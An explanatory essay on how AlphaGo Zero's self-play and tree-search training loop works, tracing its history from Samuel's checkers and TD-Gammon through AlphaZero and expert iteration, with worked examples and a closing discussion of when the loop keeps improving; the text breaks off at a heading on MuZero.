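# Learning from one's own search: the AlphaGo Zero method and whether it works for language-model agents

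## What does it mean for an AI system to produce its own training data?

Machine-learning systems improve by adjusting many numbers, called weights, to fit data. People usually produce this data. A program that learns to label photographs fits labels that people typed, and a chess program can learn from the recorded moves of masters. Researchers call this supervised learning. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts at a task, receives a score for each, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. The record of those attempts is training data that the system produced itself. The best-known case is AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that DeepMind published in 2017. It began with random moves, played millions of games against itself and reached superhuman strength without learning from any human games.

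Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues argue in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero, that expert data is often expensive, unreliable or unavailable, and that even good data may limit a system that imitates it. Backgammon provides an example. For about thirty years, nearly all experts played certain opening rolls with a risky move called slotting, and a program that imitated them would have done the same. Then TD-Gammon, a program that had learned from its own games, rated a different move higher. A few top players tried that move and won tournaments with it, and slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments by the time Tesauro published *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* in 1995.

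A system that learns from its own attempts, though, only gets a score for the actions it tried, whereas an expert's move would show it what to do. It has to find good actions by trial before it can reinforce them, and something has to score its attempts.

### A worked example

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to show all the machinery. In this position it is crosses' turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares:

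```
X X O
4 O X
7 O 9
```

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in a situation. A beginner's policy might give each of the three empty squares a probability of one third. The *reward* is a number that measures how well an attempt went. Here it is +1 if crosses win, 0 for a draw and −1 if noughts win. A *rollout* is one attempt played to the end. Only six rollouts are possible from this position.

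| Crosses take | What can follow | Average if noughts reply at random | Result if noughts reply well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | noughts take 4: draw; noughts take 9: crosses win | +½ | 0 |
| 4 | noughts take 7 and win; noughts take 9: crosses win | 0 | −1 |
| 9 | noughts take 7 and win; noughts take 4: draw | −½ | −1 |

A *value function* estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation. If both sides move at random, the position is worth 0 to crosses, the average of the third column. If crosses move at random and noughts reply well, it is worth −⅔. A position's value therefore depends on how both players will play from there.

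Drawing up the table is a *tree search*, which starts at the current position and follows the branches of possible continuations. The search requires a *simulator*, a program that works out the result of an action and can return to any earlier situation, because the search must undo the move on square 7 before it can try square 4. It also requires a *verifier*, which checks whether a result is correct or scores how good it is. For noughts and crosses, the verifier can be a few lines of code that look for three in a row.

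The search has found that square 7 is the best choice, which the beginner's policy did not reflect. Square 7 is worth +½ against a random opponent, whereas a random choice was worth 0. A learning step can then adjust the policy so that it immediately gives square 7 a high probability, without a table. Alternating between searching for better answers and training the policy to give them directly is called *expert iteration*.

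In *self-play* the same policy, or a copy of it, also plays noughts. As the copy learns to reply well, the results move from the third column of the table towards the fourth, and crosses trains against a stronger opponent that nobody had to supply. A full game is harder to learn from because a loss gives only a single −1 at the end, which doesn't identify the move that was to blame. The problem of identifying that move is called *credit assignment*.

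### Language models as policies

A language model is a policy too. Its situation is the text so far, its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words), and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A thousand-token reply is like a game of a thousand moves, with many thousands of legal options at each move. In its first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of existing text, most of it written by people, so it starts by imitating human examples.

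The model becomes an agent when a surrounding program carries out some of what it writes, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message. The program adds the outcome to the text, and the model uses it to choose its next step. One rollout may consist of hundreds of steps over several hours, and the reward may depend on whether a piece of software passes its tests at the end. It is easy to delete text and start again from an earlier point, but hard to take back a message that somebody has read.

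### From checkers to Go

Self-play is nearly as old as machine learning. In 1959 Samuel, an engineer at IBM, described a checkers program that looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features. To find good weights, the program played against itself. One player, "Alpha", adjusted its weights after every move. The other, "Beta", kept its weights fixed during each game and copied Alpha's when Alpha won.

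Samuel noticed that the program needed some measure of good play to correct its scoring formula, but the only measure it had was the formula itself. He used look-ahead to solve this. A score computed several moves ahead is more trustworthy than the score of the present position, even when the same formula produces both, because less of the game remains to be guessed. The program therefore adjusted the formula's weights to bring the immediate score closer to the look-ahead score. Search supplied the training targets, as it would in AlphaGo Zero nearly sixty years later.

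Over a first series of 28 games, Alpha improved from extremely poor play to that of "a better-than-average player", but it learned erratically. One fault was in how the program assigned credit. It credited positions that allowed a spectacular move instead of the quiet moves that had led to them. The program also relied heavily on Samuel, who wrote the list of 38 features from which it picked 16 at a time and fixed the rule that having more pieces is good. Samuel noted that if the sign of that rule were reversed, the program would get better and better at give-away checkers, in which players try to lose all their pieces.

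By the early 1990s self-play had brought a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, close to the best human players. Tesauro replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that estimated the outcome of the game from any position. The network chose the moves for both sides, always taking the one with the best estimate, and after each move changed its weights w by

w(t+1) − w(t) = α · [Y(t+1) − Y(t)] · Σ λ^(t−k) ∇Y(k), summed over k = 1 to t.

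Here Y(t) is the network's estimate of the outcome at move t, and the square bracket is the change in that estimate after one more move. The sum applies this correction to the preceding positions, and the factor λ, between 0 and 1, gives older positions a smaller share. ∇Y(k) is the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate at move k, and α sets the size of the step. At the end of the game, the true result replaces the next estimate. Real information about the outcome enters only at this point, and its effect reaches earlier positions gradually, over many games.

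Tesauro's earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from recorded expert games using hand-made features, and won the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. TD-Gammon started with random weights and only the raw board as input, and matched Neurogammon after playing 200,000 games against itself. With Neurogammon's features added, it played far better than Neurogammon, and a later version that also searched two moves deep lost a 40-game session to the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. Self-play therefore worked better than imitating experts, but the strongest version still relied on human knowledge of which features of the board matter.

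Backgammon may have been a lucky choice, because the dice push the game into varied positions and ensure that even random players eventually finish. Tesauro warned that in a game without chance, a program that trains against itself might explore a narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that works only there.

Programs took another two decades to master Go, which has no dice. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) recounts that chess programs, from Alan Turing's 1952 proposal to Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, all paired a search function with an evaluation function. Go has about 250 legal moves per position, compared with 35 in chess, and nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. In 2006, *Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) improved Go programs by searching selectively instead of trying every move. It gradually grows a tree of continuations, spends most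 effort on moves that look promising or that it has seldom tried, and in its original form judges a position by playing semi-random games from there to the end. Programs using MCTS reached strong amateur level and stayed there.

AlphaGo added neural networks and began from human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from an online Go server, until it predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. They then had it play earlier versions of itself and reinforced the winner's moves. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to imitate human moves.

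There were too few human games to train AlphaGo's value network. Neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share one result, so the network memorised the games. Its error was 0.19 on the positions it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then had AlphaGo's policy network play itself 30 million times and took one position from each game. With this data, the error was 0.226 on training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the memorising had almost stopped. Self-made data was useful here because there was so much of it, regardless of any limit on human skill.

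During a match, AlphaGo chose moves using MCTS. The policy network proposed moves, and the search scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of a fast rollout to the end of the game. The policy network trained to imitate human players worked better for proposing moves than the one trained by self-play, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, whereas reinforcement learning had narrowed the network towards a single best one. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015, and a later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, 4–1 in March 2016.

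AlphaGo Zero was trained without the human games used by earlier versions. Its input was only the stones on the board, with no hand-made features. It also merged the policy and value networks into one, and its search no longer played rollouts to the end of the game. It kept the rules of Go, which provided a perfect simulator and an exact verifier. The largest change was that AlphaGo Zero searched at every move of its training games and learned from what the search found, whereas the AlphaGo of the 2016 paper trained its networks without tree search and searched only when it played. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

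### Search, learning from search, and new problems

AlphaGo Zero's method has three parts, though accounts of it often treat them as one idea. A system can have any of the parts without the others.

Searching at the time of use improves the answer but leaves the policy unchanged. Deep Blue examined vast numbers of positions for every move, using a hand-built evaluation function, and started the next game with the same program. A language model does something similar when it writes a hundred solutions to a programming problem and submits one that passes the tests. It needs just as much computation for the next problem.

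Training a policy on the results of search stores the improvement in the weights, where it can be reused with almost no extra computation. Weights can hold a lot of skill. AlphaGo's self-play policy network, choosing its moves without look-ahead, won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move. However, that network had learned from who won its games, not from search. The precedents for learning from search are Samuel's Alpha, on a small scale, and AlphaGo Zero. The method also depends on the search evaluating moves better than the policy it trains, since otherwise the policy has nothing to learn from it.

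Generating new problems gives the system situations in which to search and learn. In a two-player game, self-play does this automatically, because each game leads to new positions and the opponent improves along with the learner. TD-Gammon generated its training positions this way with hardly any search. In mathematics there is no opponent, so someone has to pose the problems, and the learner learns little from a fixed collection once it can solve everything in it.

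Tesauro recognized in 1995 that unlimited experience might not be available outside games. A program can simulate as many board games as it needs, but a robot has to deal with the physical world, and a trading program may have only a fixed stretch of market history. Language-model agents face both situations. Some of their tasks end in a proof or a program that a machine can check in seconds, while in others an attempt is slow, expensive or impossible to undo. Whether the AlphaGo Zero method works for these agents depends on which of its parts (search, learning from search and generating new problems) carry over to which tasks.

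## How does AlphaGo Zero's training loop work, step by step?

AlphaGo Zero learns through self-play. A neural network guides a tree search, which chooses the moves for both sides of a game. The network then trains on the search's choices and the game's final result, and the retrained network guides the next searches. Silver and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in October 2017, in enough detail for other groups to rebuild it.

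The program has a single network that takes a position s and outputs a policy p and a value v, using almost all the same weights for both. The policy p is a vector of 362 probabilities, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The value v is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

The network's input is a stack of 17 grids, each 19 × 19. Eight grids show the current player's stones at the last eight time steps, eight show the opponent's, and one gives the colour to play. The network needs the history because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position, and the colour because White receives extra points for moving second.

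### One simulation

Before each move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. A simulation is much shorter than a game. It follows one path down the tree of continuations, adds a single new position at the end, and carries an estimate of that position back to the top. For every move a from every position s in the tree, the program keeps three numbers:

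- P(s,a), the probability that the network gave the move when the search first evaluated s
- N(s,a), the number of simulations that have taken the move
- Q(s,a), the average of the estimates that those simulations brought back

Each simulation has four steps.

1. *Select.* From the current position, the search takes the move with the highest Q(s,a) + U(s,a), where U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)). The sum covers all moves b from s, and c is a constant. The search repeats this choice at each position until it reaches the edge of the tree.
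2. *Expand.* The search adds the new position to the tree and sets N and Q to zero for each of its moves.
3. *Evaluate.* The network computes p and v for the new position. The probabilities in p become the P values of its moves. If the game is over at that point, the exact score under the rules replaces v.
4. *Back up.* The search retraces its path, adds 1 to the N of every move on it, and includes the new estimate in each Q. The sign of the estimate flips from one level to the next, because a good position for one player is equally bad for the other.

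Researchers call the selection rule PUCT, for "predictor" plus "upper confidence bounds applied to trees". Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has seldom tried. Each visit to a move increases the denominator of that move's bonus, while the square root grows slowly with visits to any move. The bonus therefore shrinks for moves the search visits often and slowly grows for moves it rarely visits. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, describes the network's outputs as reducing the tree in two ways. The policy reduces its breadth, since the search spends almost no visits on moves with a tiny P, and the value reduces its depth, since the search doesn't have to play to the end of the game.

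### A selection with numbers

Suppose a player has three moves, A, B and C, and c = 1.5. The search has made 15 visits, and √15 is about 3.87.

| Move | P | N | Q | U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 1.5 × 0.6 × 3.87 / 11 = 0.32 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.3 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.5 × 0.3 × 3.87 / 5 = 0.35 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.05 | 1.5 × 0.1 × 3.87 / 2 = 0.29 | 0.24 |

The next simulation takes B, although the network gave A twice the probability. If this simulation returns an estimate of +0.30, B then has 5 visits and an average of (4 × 0.25 + 0.30) / 5 = 0.26. The new totals are about 0.43, 0.56 and 0.25, so the search takes B again. If B's average stays at 0.26, the search goes back to A after B's ninth visit, because by then B's bonus has shrunk enough that A has the higher total.

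The constant c sets how much the search explores. DeepMind tuned its search settings automatically. The 1.5 in the example is the value used in ELF, Facebook's open-source reimplementation. *Improving Model and Search for Computer Go* (2021) found in tests that the best value of c rises with the size of the search, and that it was only about 0.15 for a search of 32 evaluations, far fewer than ELF makes.

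### From visit counts to a training target

When the simulations are finished, the search turns its visit counts into move probabilities π:

π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ N(b)^(1/τ)

The number τ is called the temperature. At τ = 1, π(a) is the share of simulations that took move a. As τ approaches 0, all the probability goes to the most visited move. Visit counts are more reliable than Q because a move can have a high average after one lucky estimate, but it gets many visits only if its average stays high.

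The table below continues the example with τ = 1, keeping the three averages fixed at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.05 for simplicity. (In a real search they would shift as the tree deepened.)

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's first guess, p | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| π after 15 visits | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| π after 100 visits | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| π after 1,600 visits | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.01 |

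After 15 visits, the search has mostly followed the network. After 100 it favors B, and after 1,600 it has nearly settled on B. The network is then trained to output the last row without a search. When a similar position comes up, B starts with a high P, and the search can use its simulations to look further ahead.

Silver and colleagues describe the cycle as a form of policy iteration, a classic method that alternates between estimating how good a policy is and improving it. The search improves the policy, since it usually picks much stronger moves than the network alone, and the game results are used to estimate how good the policy is. In 2014, Guo and colleagues had already used tree search to produce training data for a network that played Atari video games. But their search never used the trained network, so the search got no better and the process stopped after one round.

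### Generating the games

For each position in a training game, AlphaGo Zero stores a record (s, π, z), where z is +1 if the player to move won the game and −1 if that player lost. A game of 200 moves yields 200 records, each with its own π, but all 200 values of z come from the same game result.

To save time, the program resigns games that look lost. This could bias the data if it resigns games it could have won. To check for this, the team turned resignation off in 10% of games and measured how often the program would have resigned a game that it went on to win. The resignation threshold was adjusted automatically to keep that rate below 5%.

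A program that always played its most visited move against itself would repeatedly play much the same game. AlphaGo Zero adds variety in two ways. One is to set τ to 1 for the first 30 moves of each game, so that it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits. With the 100-visit figures above, it would play A 39% of the time. From move 31 onwards it always plays the most visited move.

The other device adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the position where each search starts:

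P(s,a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The values η come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random probabilities that sum to 1. With the setting used here (0.03), each draw puts most of the probability on a few moves. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 0.001 and the noise gives it 0.5. Its P becomes about 0.126, which is high enough for the search to explore it. If the move turns out badly, its Q falls and the search drops it, so the noise doesn't force the program to play odd moves.

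### What the network learns from the records

Training adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains v to predict the winner. In a balanced position, the result of a single game is mostly noise, but the noise averages out over many games. If players win 57.5% of games from a certain type of position, the value that minimises the squared error is 0.575 − 0.425 = 0.15.

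The middle term is −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves. Minimizing it moves p toward the search's probabilities, π, and it is smallest when the two are equal. In the example, with the 100-visit π as the target, the term starts at about 0.97 and can fall to 0.79. Training reduces it by raising the probability of B and lowering those of A and C. The network thus gets a detailed correction at every position, which makes credit assignment easier.

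The last term penalises large weights, which discourages the network from memorising its data. The team set its constant c to 0.0001, and this c is different from the constant in the selection rule. The value and policy terms count equally.

### The gate

Self-play, training and testing run at the same time. Each training step uses 2,048 positions drawn at random from the latest 500,000 games. After every 1,000 steps, the program saves a copy of the network and tests it in 400 games against the best network so far, with both sides using 1,600 simulations per move. If the new network wins more than 55% of the games, it replaces the old one and generates the next training games, in batches of 25,000. Otherwise the old network continues to generate them.

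The 55% threshold makes it unlikely that a new network will pass by luck. In 400 games between equal players, the share of wins typically varies by about 2.5 percentage points either way, so an equally strong network would pass only about once in forty tries. The test prevents a bad stretch of training from lowering the quality of the next games, but it also holds back some small real improvements.

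### The two training runs

DeepMind's first run lasted about three days. A network of 20 residual blocks (a standard building unit in image recognition) started from random weights and trained on 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol and had trained for several months. After 72 hours the two programs played each other under the same conditions as Lee Sedol's match in Seoul, with two hours per player. AlphaGo Zero won 100–0, using 4 TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks) while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

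AlphaGo Zero's style of play changed during training. After three hours it captured stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it showed a grasp of territory, influence and which groups of stones can survive. It found many of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, and later came to prefer variations that professionals had not known. Oddly, it was late to learn "ladders", long chases across the board that human players study in their first lessons.

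A second run used a 40-block network, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had itself beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. It used the same learning algorithm and type of network as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept hand-made features and rollouts. AlphaGo Zero won without any of these, though we can't tell from the match which of them, if any, held Master back.

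Silver and Hassabis (2017), in DeepMind's announcement *AlphaGo Zero*, credit most of the gain over AlphaGo Lee to the new algorithm. An experiment in the *Nature* paper suggests that the network's design also mattered a great deal. The team trained four networks on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older design with residual blocks added over 600 points on the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

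The team also rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds per move.

| Player | Elo rating | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40-day run) | 5,185 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | 4 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | 48 TPUs |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 | 176 GPUs |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 | |

When the network played its most probable move without searching, it was almost as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 graphics processors. Adding search raised the same network's rating by another 2,130 Elo points. Taken literally, the Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, though no one could check odds that long. Training had taught the network much of what look-ahead can find, but not all of it, even after 29 million games. The gap was probably smaller during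 training, because those searches took 0.4 seconds instead of five.

The method has since become much cheaper. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo, David Wu's open-source program, which uses the same kind of loop about 50 times more efficiently than ELF. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview *Eric Jang*, the robotics researcher, who had just rebuilt the system with AI coding tools, estimated that such a project costs a few thousand dollars in rented computing. DeepMind had needed a research team and millions of dollars.

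### Predicting human moves is not the same as playing well

To compare self-play with imitation, the DeepMind team trained a second network with the same 20-block design on games from an online Go server. Both networks then predicted the moves and results of professional games that neither had trained on.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play (three days) |
|---|---|---|
| Professional moves predicted correctly | 54.3% | 49.0% |
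| Error in predicting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. With the same search, it also played better at first, but the self-taught network overtook it within 24 hours and ended up much stronger. Some of the self-taught network's moves that differed from the professionals' were presumably better, but they count as errors when the test is predicting what a professional would play.

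The self-taught network also predicted the winners of human games more accurately, without having seen a human game. Silver and colleagues' table shows this, although they write the opposite at one point in their main text. This part of the comparison is less even, because the team gave the value term only a hundredth of its usual weight when training the imitating network, to stop it from memorising results. Self-play produced enough games for the team to weight the value and policy terms equally.

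### What the program was given

"Without human knowledge" in the paper's title means without knowledge of how to play well. Silver and colleagues list what they did supply:

- *The exact rules.* The program knows every legal move and the position that follows from it, so its search runs on a perfect simulator. A game ends after two passes or 722 moves.
- *An exact way to score.* Human players agree between themselves which stones are dead, and usual scoring methods need that agreement. For training, the team used Tromp–Taylor rules, which let a computer score any final position without judgement.
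- *The shape of the board.* The input is a 19 × 19 grid, and the network's layers look for local patterns that may occur anywhere on it.
- *Symmetry.* A Go position keeps its meaning when someone rotates or reflects the board, so every position gives eight training examples. The search also rotates or reflects positions at random before the network evaluates them.

The program had no opening book and no built-in rules against bad moves. Earlier Go programs had a rule against filling in their own "eyes", the empty points that keep a group of stones alive, but AlphaGo Zero had to learn that filling them is usually a blunder. The list leaves out some of the team's contributions. The team used a network design that had already worked well on images, and it tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run.

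### AlphaZero: the same loop in chess and shogi

Some of this knowledge was specific to Go. Chess lacks Go's symmetry because pawns move only forwards, and many chess games end in draws. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learns chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) with one procedure. AlphaZero doesn't use symmetry, and its v estimates the expected result, with a draw worth 0. It also drops the gate, so the latest network always produces the training games, even if it is briefly worse than its predecessor. Each training search has 800 simulations instead of 1,600. The root noise depends on the game's typical number of legal moves, with a setting of 0.3 for chess, 0.15 for shogi and 0.03 for Go.

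In the first results, AlphaZero beat the chess program Stockfish in a 100-game match with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, at a fixed one minute per move. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's developers, objected that the fixed time disabled Stockfish's time management and that the program had too little memory. For the final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and ran Stockfish on the hardware configuration of the computer chess championship.

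| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish, 2016 computer champion | 155 wins, 6 losses in 1,000 games |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo, 2017 computer champion | won 91.2% |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | won 61% |

The training times are short because 5,000 TPUs generated games in parallel, producing 44 million chess games in nine hours. The Go result shows that the loop can work without symmetry or the gate. However, AlphaZero trained for longer than the AlphaGo Zero it played against, which was not the stronger version from the 40-day run.

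AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions per second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero also played differently, readily giving up pieces for a long-term advantage. In *AlphaZero*, DeepMind's article on the results, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) quote the grandmaster Matthew Sadler, who described the program's pieces swarming around the opposing king.

For decades, the best chess programs had relied on alpha–beta search, which judges a position by the best line of play for both sides and ignores the rest. AlphaZero instead averages over all the lines it has examined. Silver and colleagues suggest in the 2017 paper that averaging suits neural networks, whose estimates contain stray errors. If a network evaluates 100 equally good positions with independent random errors of about 0.2, the average of its estimates will be off by only about 0.02, whereas a search that picks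 the highest estimate will typically choose a position that the network overrates by about 0.5. In practice, errors cancel less fully because those within one part of a tree tend to be related.

This explains why AlphaZero's combination worked, but alpha–beta search can use neural networks too. Stockfish's developers added a small, fast network in 2020. Stockfish has since become stronger than Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method and was for a time about as strong as Stockfish.

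AlphaZero's generality also has limits. The team trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights, and Plaat notes that the chess network cannot play Go well. The team also had to supply each game's exact rules, a way to encode its board and moves, and a maximum game length.

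## What must hold for the loop to keep improving?

AlphaGo Zero's loop improves as long as its search finds better moves than the network would choose alone. Training teaches the network to favor those moves, so the next search starts from a better first guess. A proof guarantees progress under ideal conditions, but real programs only approximate those conditions, so the loop can stall or make the network worse.

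### Why the loop climbs

The proof concerns *policy improvement*. Suppose a player knows exactly how much each move is worth if it follows its current policy afterwards. In each position, it switches to a move worth at least as much as the current policy's average value there. The new policy is then at least as good as the old one from every position, because better moves late in a game can only raise the value of the moves that lead to them. Policy iteration repeats this process, calculating the new policy's values and switching again until no switch helps. In a finite game against a fixed opponent, it ends with the best possible policy.

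In the earlier example, the network gave moves A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the search estimated their values at 0.10, 0.25 and −0.05. Choosing moves with the network's probabilities gives an average value of 0.13. Choosing them in proportion to the search's visit counts raises the average to 0.18 after 100 visits and 0.23 after 1,600, close to the 0.25 from always playing B. A simple form of policy iteration looks only one move ahead, whereas *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that tree search improves the policy over several moves at once.

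Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed the general form of this cycle independently of AlphaGo Zero and named it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. They call the slow search an "expert" that finds good moves in particular positions, and the fast network an "apprentice" that generalises them to other positions.

The speed of learning depends on how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the new apprentice picks up. If search adds 200 Elo points and training captures 60% of that gain, the network improves by 120 points in that round. Progress stops if search no longer adds anything or if the network can't learn what search adds.

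Anthony and colleagues tested this on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of a board with a chain of stones. Their first expert was an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search with 10,000 simulations per move. Without searching, a network trained to imitate this expert won 87 of 162 games against it. When the team used the network to guide the search, the combination beat the original search in 97% of games. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but a plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original. In later rounds, new networks comfortably beat the experts from earlier rounds.

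The team also compared two training targets for the apprentice. One network learned only which move the search chose, and another learned the share of visits each move received. They predicted the search's choice about equally well, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%, but the network trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger. Visit shares show when two moves are nearly as good as each other, so the network can be less accurate in those positions and more accurate where a mistake would do more harm.

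Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, worked out what these visit shares represent. They approximate the policy y that maximises

Σ q(a)·y(a) − λ · KL(p, y)

Here q(a) is the search's estimate of a move's value and p is the network's policy. KL(p, y) = Σ p(a) log(p(a)/y(a)) measures how far y departs from p, and it is zero when they are equal. The weight λ is c·√N/(k + N), for N simulations and k legal moves. It shrinks as the search grows, so a short search stays close to the network's guess and a long one relies on its own estimates. For the three-move example, the formula gives almost the same numbers as the search:

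| Simulations | λ | Best y for A, B, C | Visit shares for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.146 | 0.39, 0.57, 0.04 | 0.39, 0.58, 0.03 |
| 1,600 | 0.037 | 0.14, 0.85, 0.01 | 0.14, 0.85, 0.01 |

Search usually helps because, under the formula, the best y never has a lower average value than p: choosing y = p makes the penalty zero. Search may still fail to help if the values in q are wrong or the visit shares are far from the best y. If the values stay constant, each move's visit share differs from its share in the best y by at most (k − 1)/(k + N). This limit is 0.18 for full-size Go with 1,600 simulations. For 9 × 9 Go, which has 82 possible moves, it is 0.83 with 16 simulations, so it guarantees almost nothing.

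### When search makes the policy worse

*Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which search makes play worse. Three moves are worth 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A player that samples its moves from these probabilities scores 0.2 on average. A search with two simulations tries the two most probable moves, finds that both are worth 0, and plays one of them, so it scores 0 even though both its estimates were exactly right. AlphaZero adds random noise at the start of each search, but this doesn't reliably prevent the problem and can worsen the choices of a network that was already right.

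Their remedy changes how the search picks its candidates:

1. For each move, draw a random number g from a Gumbel distribution and add it to the logarithm of the network's probability. The move with the highest total is then a fair random draw from the network's policy, and the top n are n different draws.
2. Search only those n moves.
3. Play the candidate with the highest total after adding a bonus that rises with its estimated value.

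Both choices use the same random numbers, so the move the network alone would have drawn is always among the candidates. The search replaces it only with a move of higher estimated value. If the estimates are right, the average can't fall, even with two simulations. In the example, the good move is among the two candidates 49% of the time, so a large enough bonus raises the average from 0.2 to 0.49.

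With a larger simulation budget, the method eliminates candidate moves in rounds. For example, it splits 200 simulations over 16 candidates into four rounds of 50 and drops the worse half after each round. For training, it gives every unvisited move the policy's estimated average value, so that moves aren't penalized for being unvisited.

Danihelka and colleagues tested the change on 9 × 9 Go with MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. The standard version failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, whereas the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On the full board with 400 simulations, the Gumbel version was at least as good as the standard one. Better search design can therefore largely solve the problem of having few simulations per move.

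Wrong value estimates are harder to fix. In his interview with Dwarkesh, Eric Jang, who rebuilt AlphaGo, described one way they arise. If a program resigns every lost game early, its recent training data may contain no finished positions. The network then gets worse at evaluating endgames, and the search passes its bad estimates back up the tree until they override a good policy. Jang suggests playing a tenth of games to the end, as AlphaGo Zero did. Extra simulations help only if some of them reach the end of the game, where the rules determine the result.

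### A program that copied the winners

Jang also spent weeks on a bug that shows why the training target matters. His program used search to choose its moves against KataGo, and he then trained the network to imitate the winner's moves. AlphaGo Zero instead learns from the moves favored by search at every position, whether the player won or lost. In the Dwarkesh Podcast transcript, Jang recalls that his program's win rate climbed to about 50% and stuck there.

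He explains the problem with a simplified example. Two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves, and one of them wins 51–49. Suppose one unusually good move produced the extra win and all the other moves were ordinary. The winners made 15,000 of the 30,000 moves. Training on the winners' moves gives the network one useful example and 14,999 that teach it to do what it already does.

The score doesn't show which player is better. Luck alone typically shifts the result of 100 games between equal players by about five wins either way. It would take about 10,000 games for a true win rate of 51% to differ from 50% by two standard deviations.

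Search avoids this by finding a possible improvement at each position separately. The same 100 games yield 30,000 training targets, including those for moves in lost games. Jang's training data sometimes included KataGo's winning moves, which probably explains the early progress. While his program was weaker, most of the winning moves were KataGo's, so it was imitating a stronger player. It lost that advantage once the two were level.

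Learning from wins can still work if there are enough games, as it did for AlphaGo's 2016 policy network. It works better if the expected result is subtracted from the actual one, so that the policy changes only when a result is better or worse than expected. In Hex, Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard method that reinforces the moves that led to a good result. Both started from the same network. For the same number of network evaluations, expert iteration produced stronger policies and improved steadily in every round.

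### What Go provides

Go meets six conditions that make all this possible.

| Condition | How Go meets it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A simulator that can return to any position | The rules determine what follows each move | The search can't compare continuations |
| A cheap, exact score | A short program can score any final board | The value function learns from wrong or scarce results |
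| A limited set of moves | There are at most 362 | The search tries each move too rarely to judge it |
| Some success from random play | One side wins every game | Every attempt gets the same score |
| An opponent that stays matched | The opponent is a copy of the learner | Games become hopeless or too easy |
| Wide coverage of situations | Random choices vary millions of games | The network misjudges unfamiliar positions |

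Later systems lacked one or more of these conditions. Most of them found a substitute, often by relying more heavily on another condition.

### Learning the rules: MuZero

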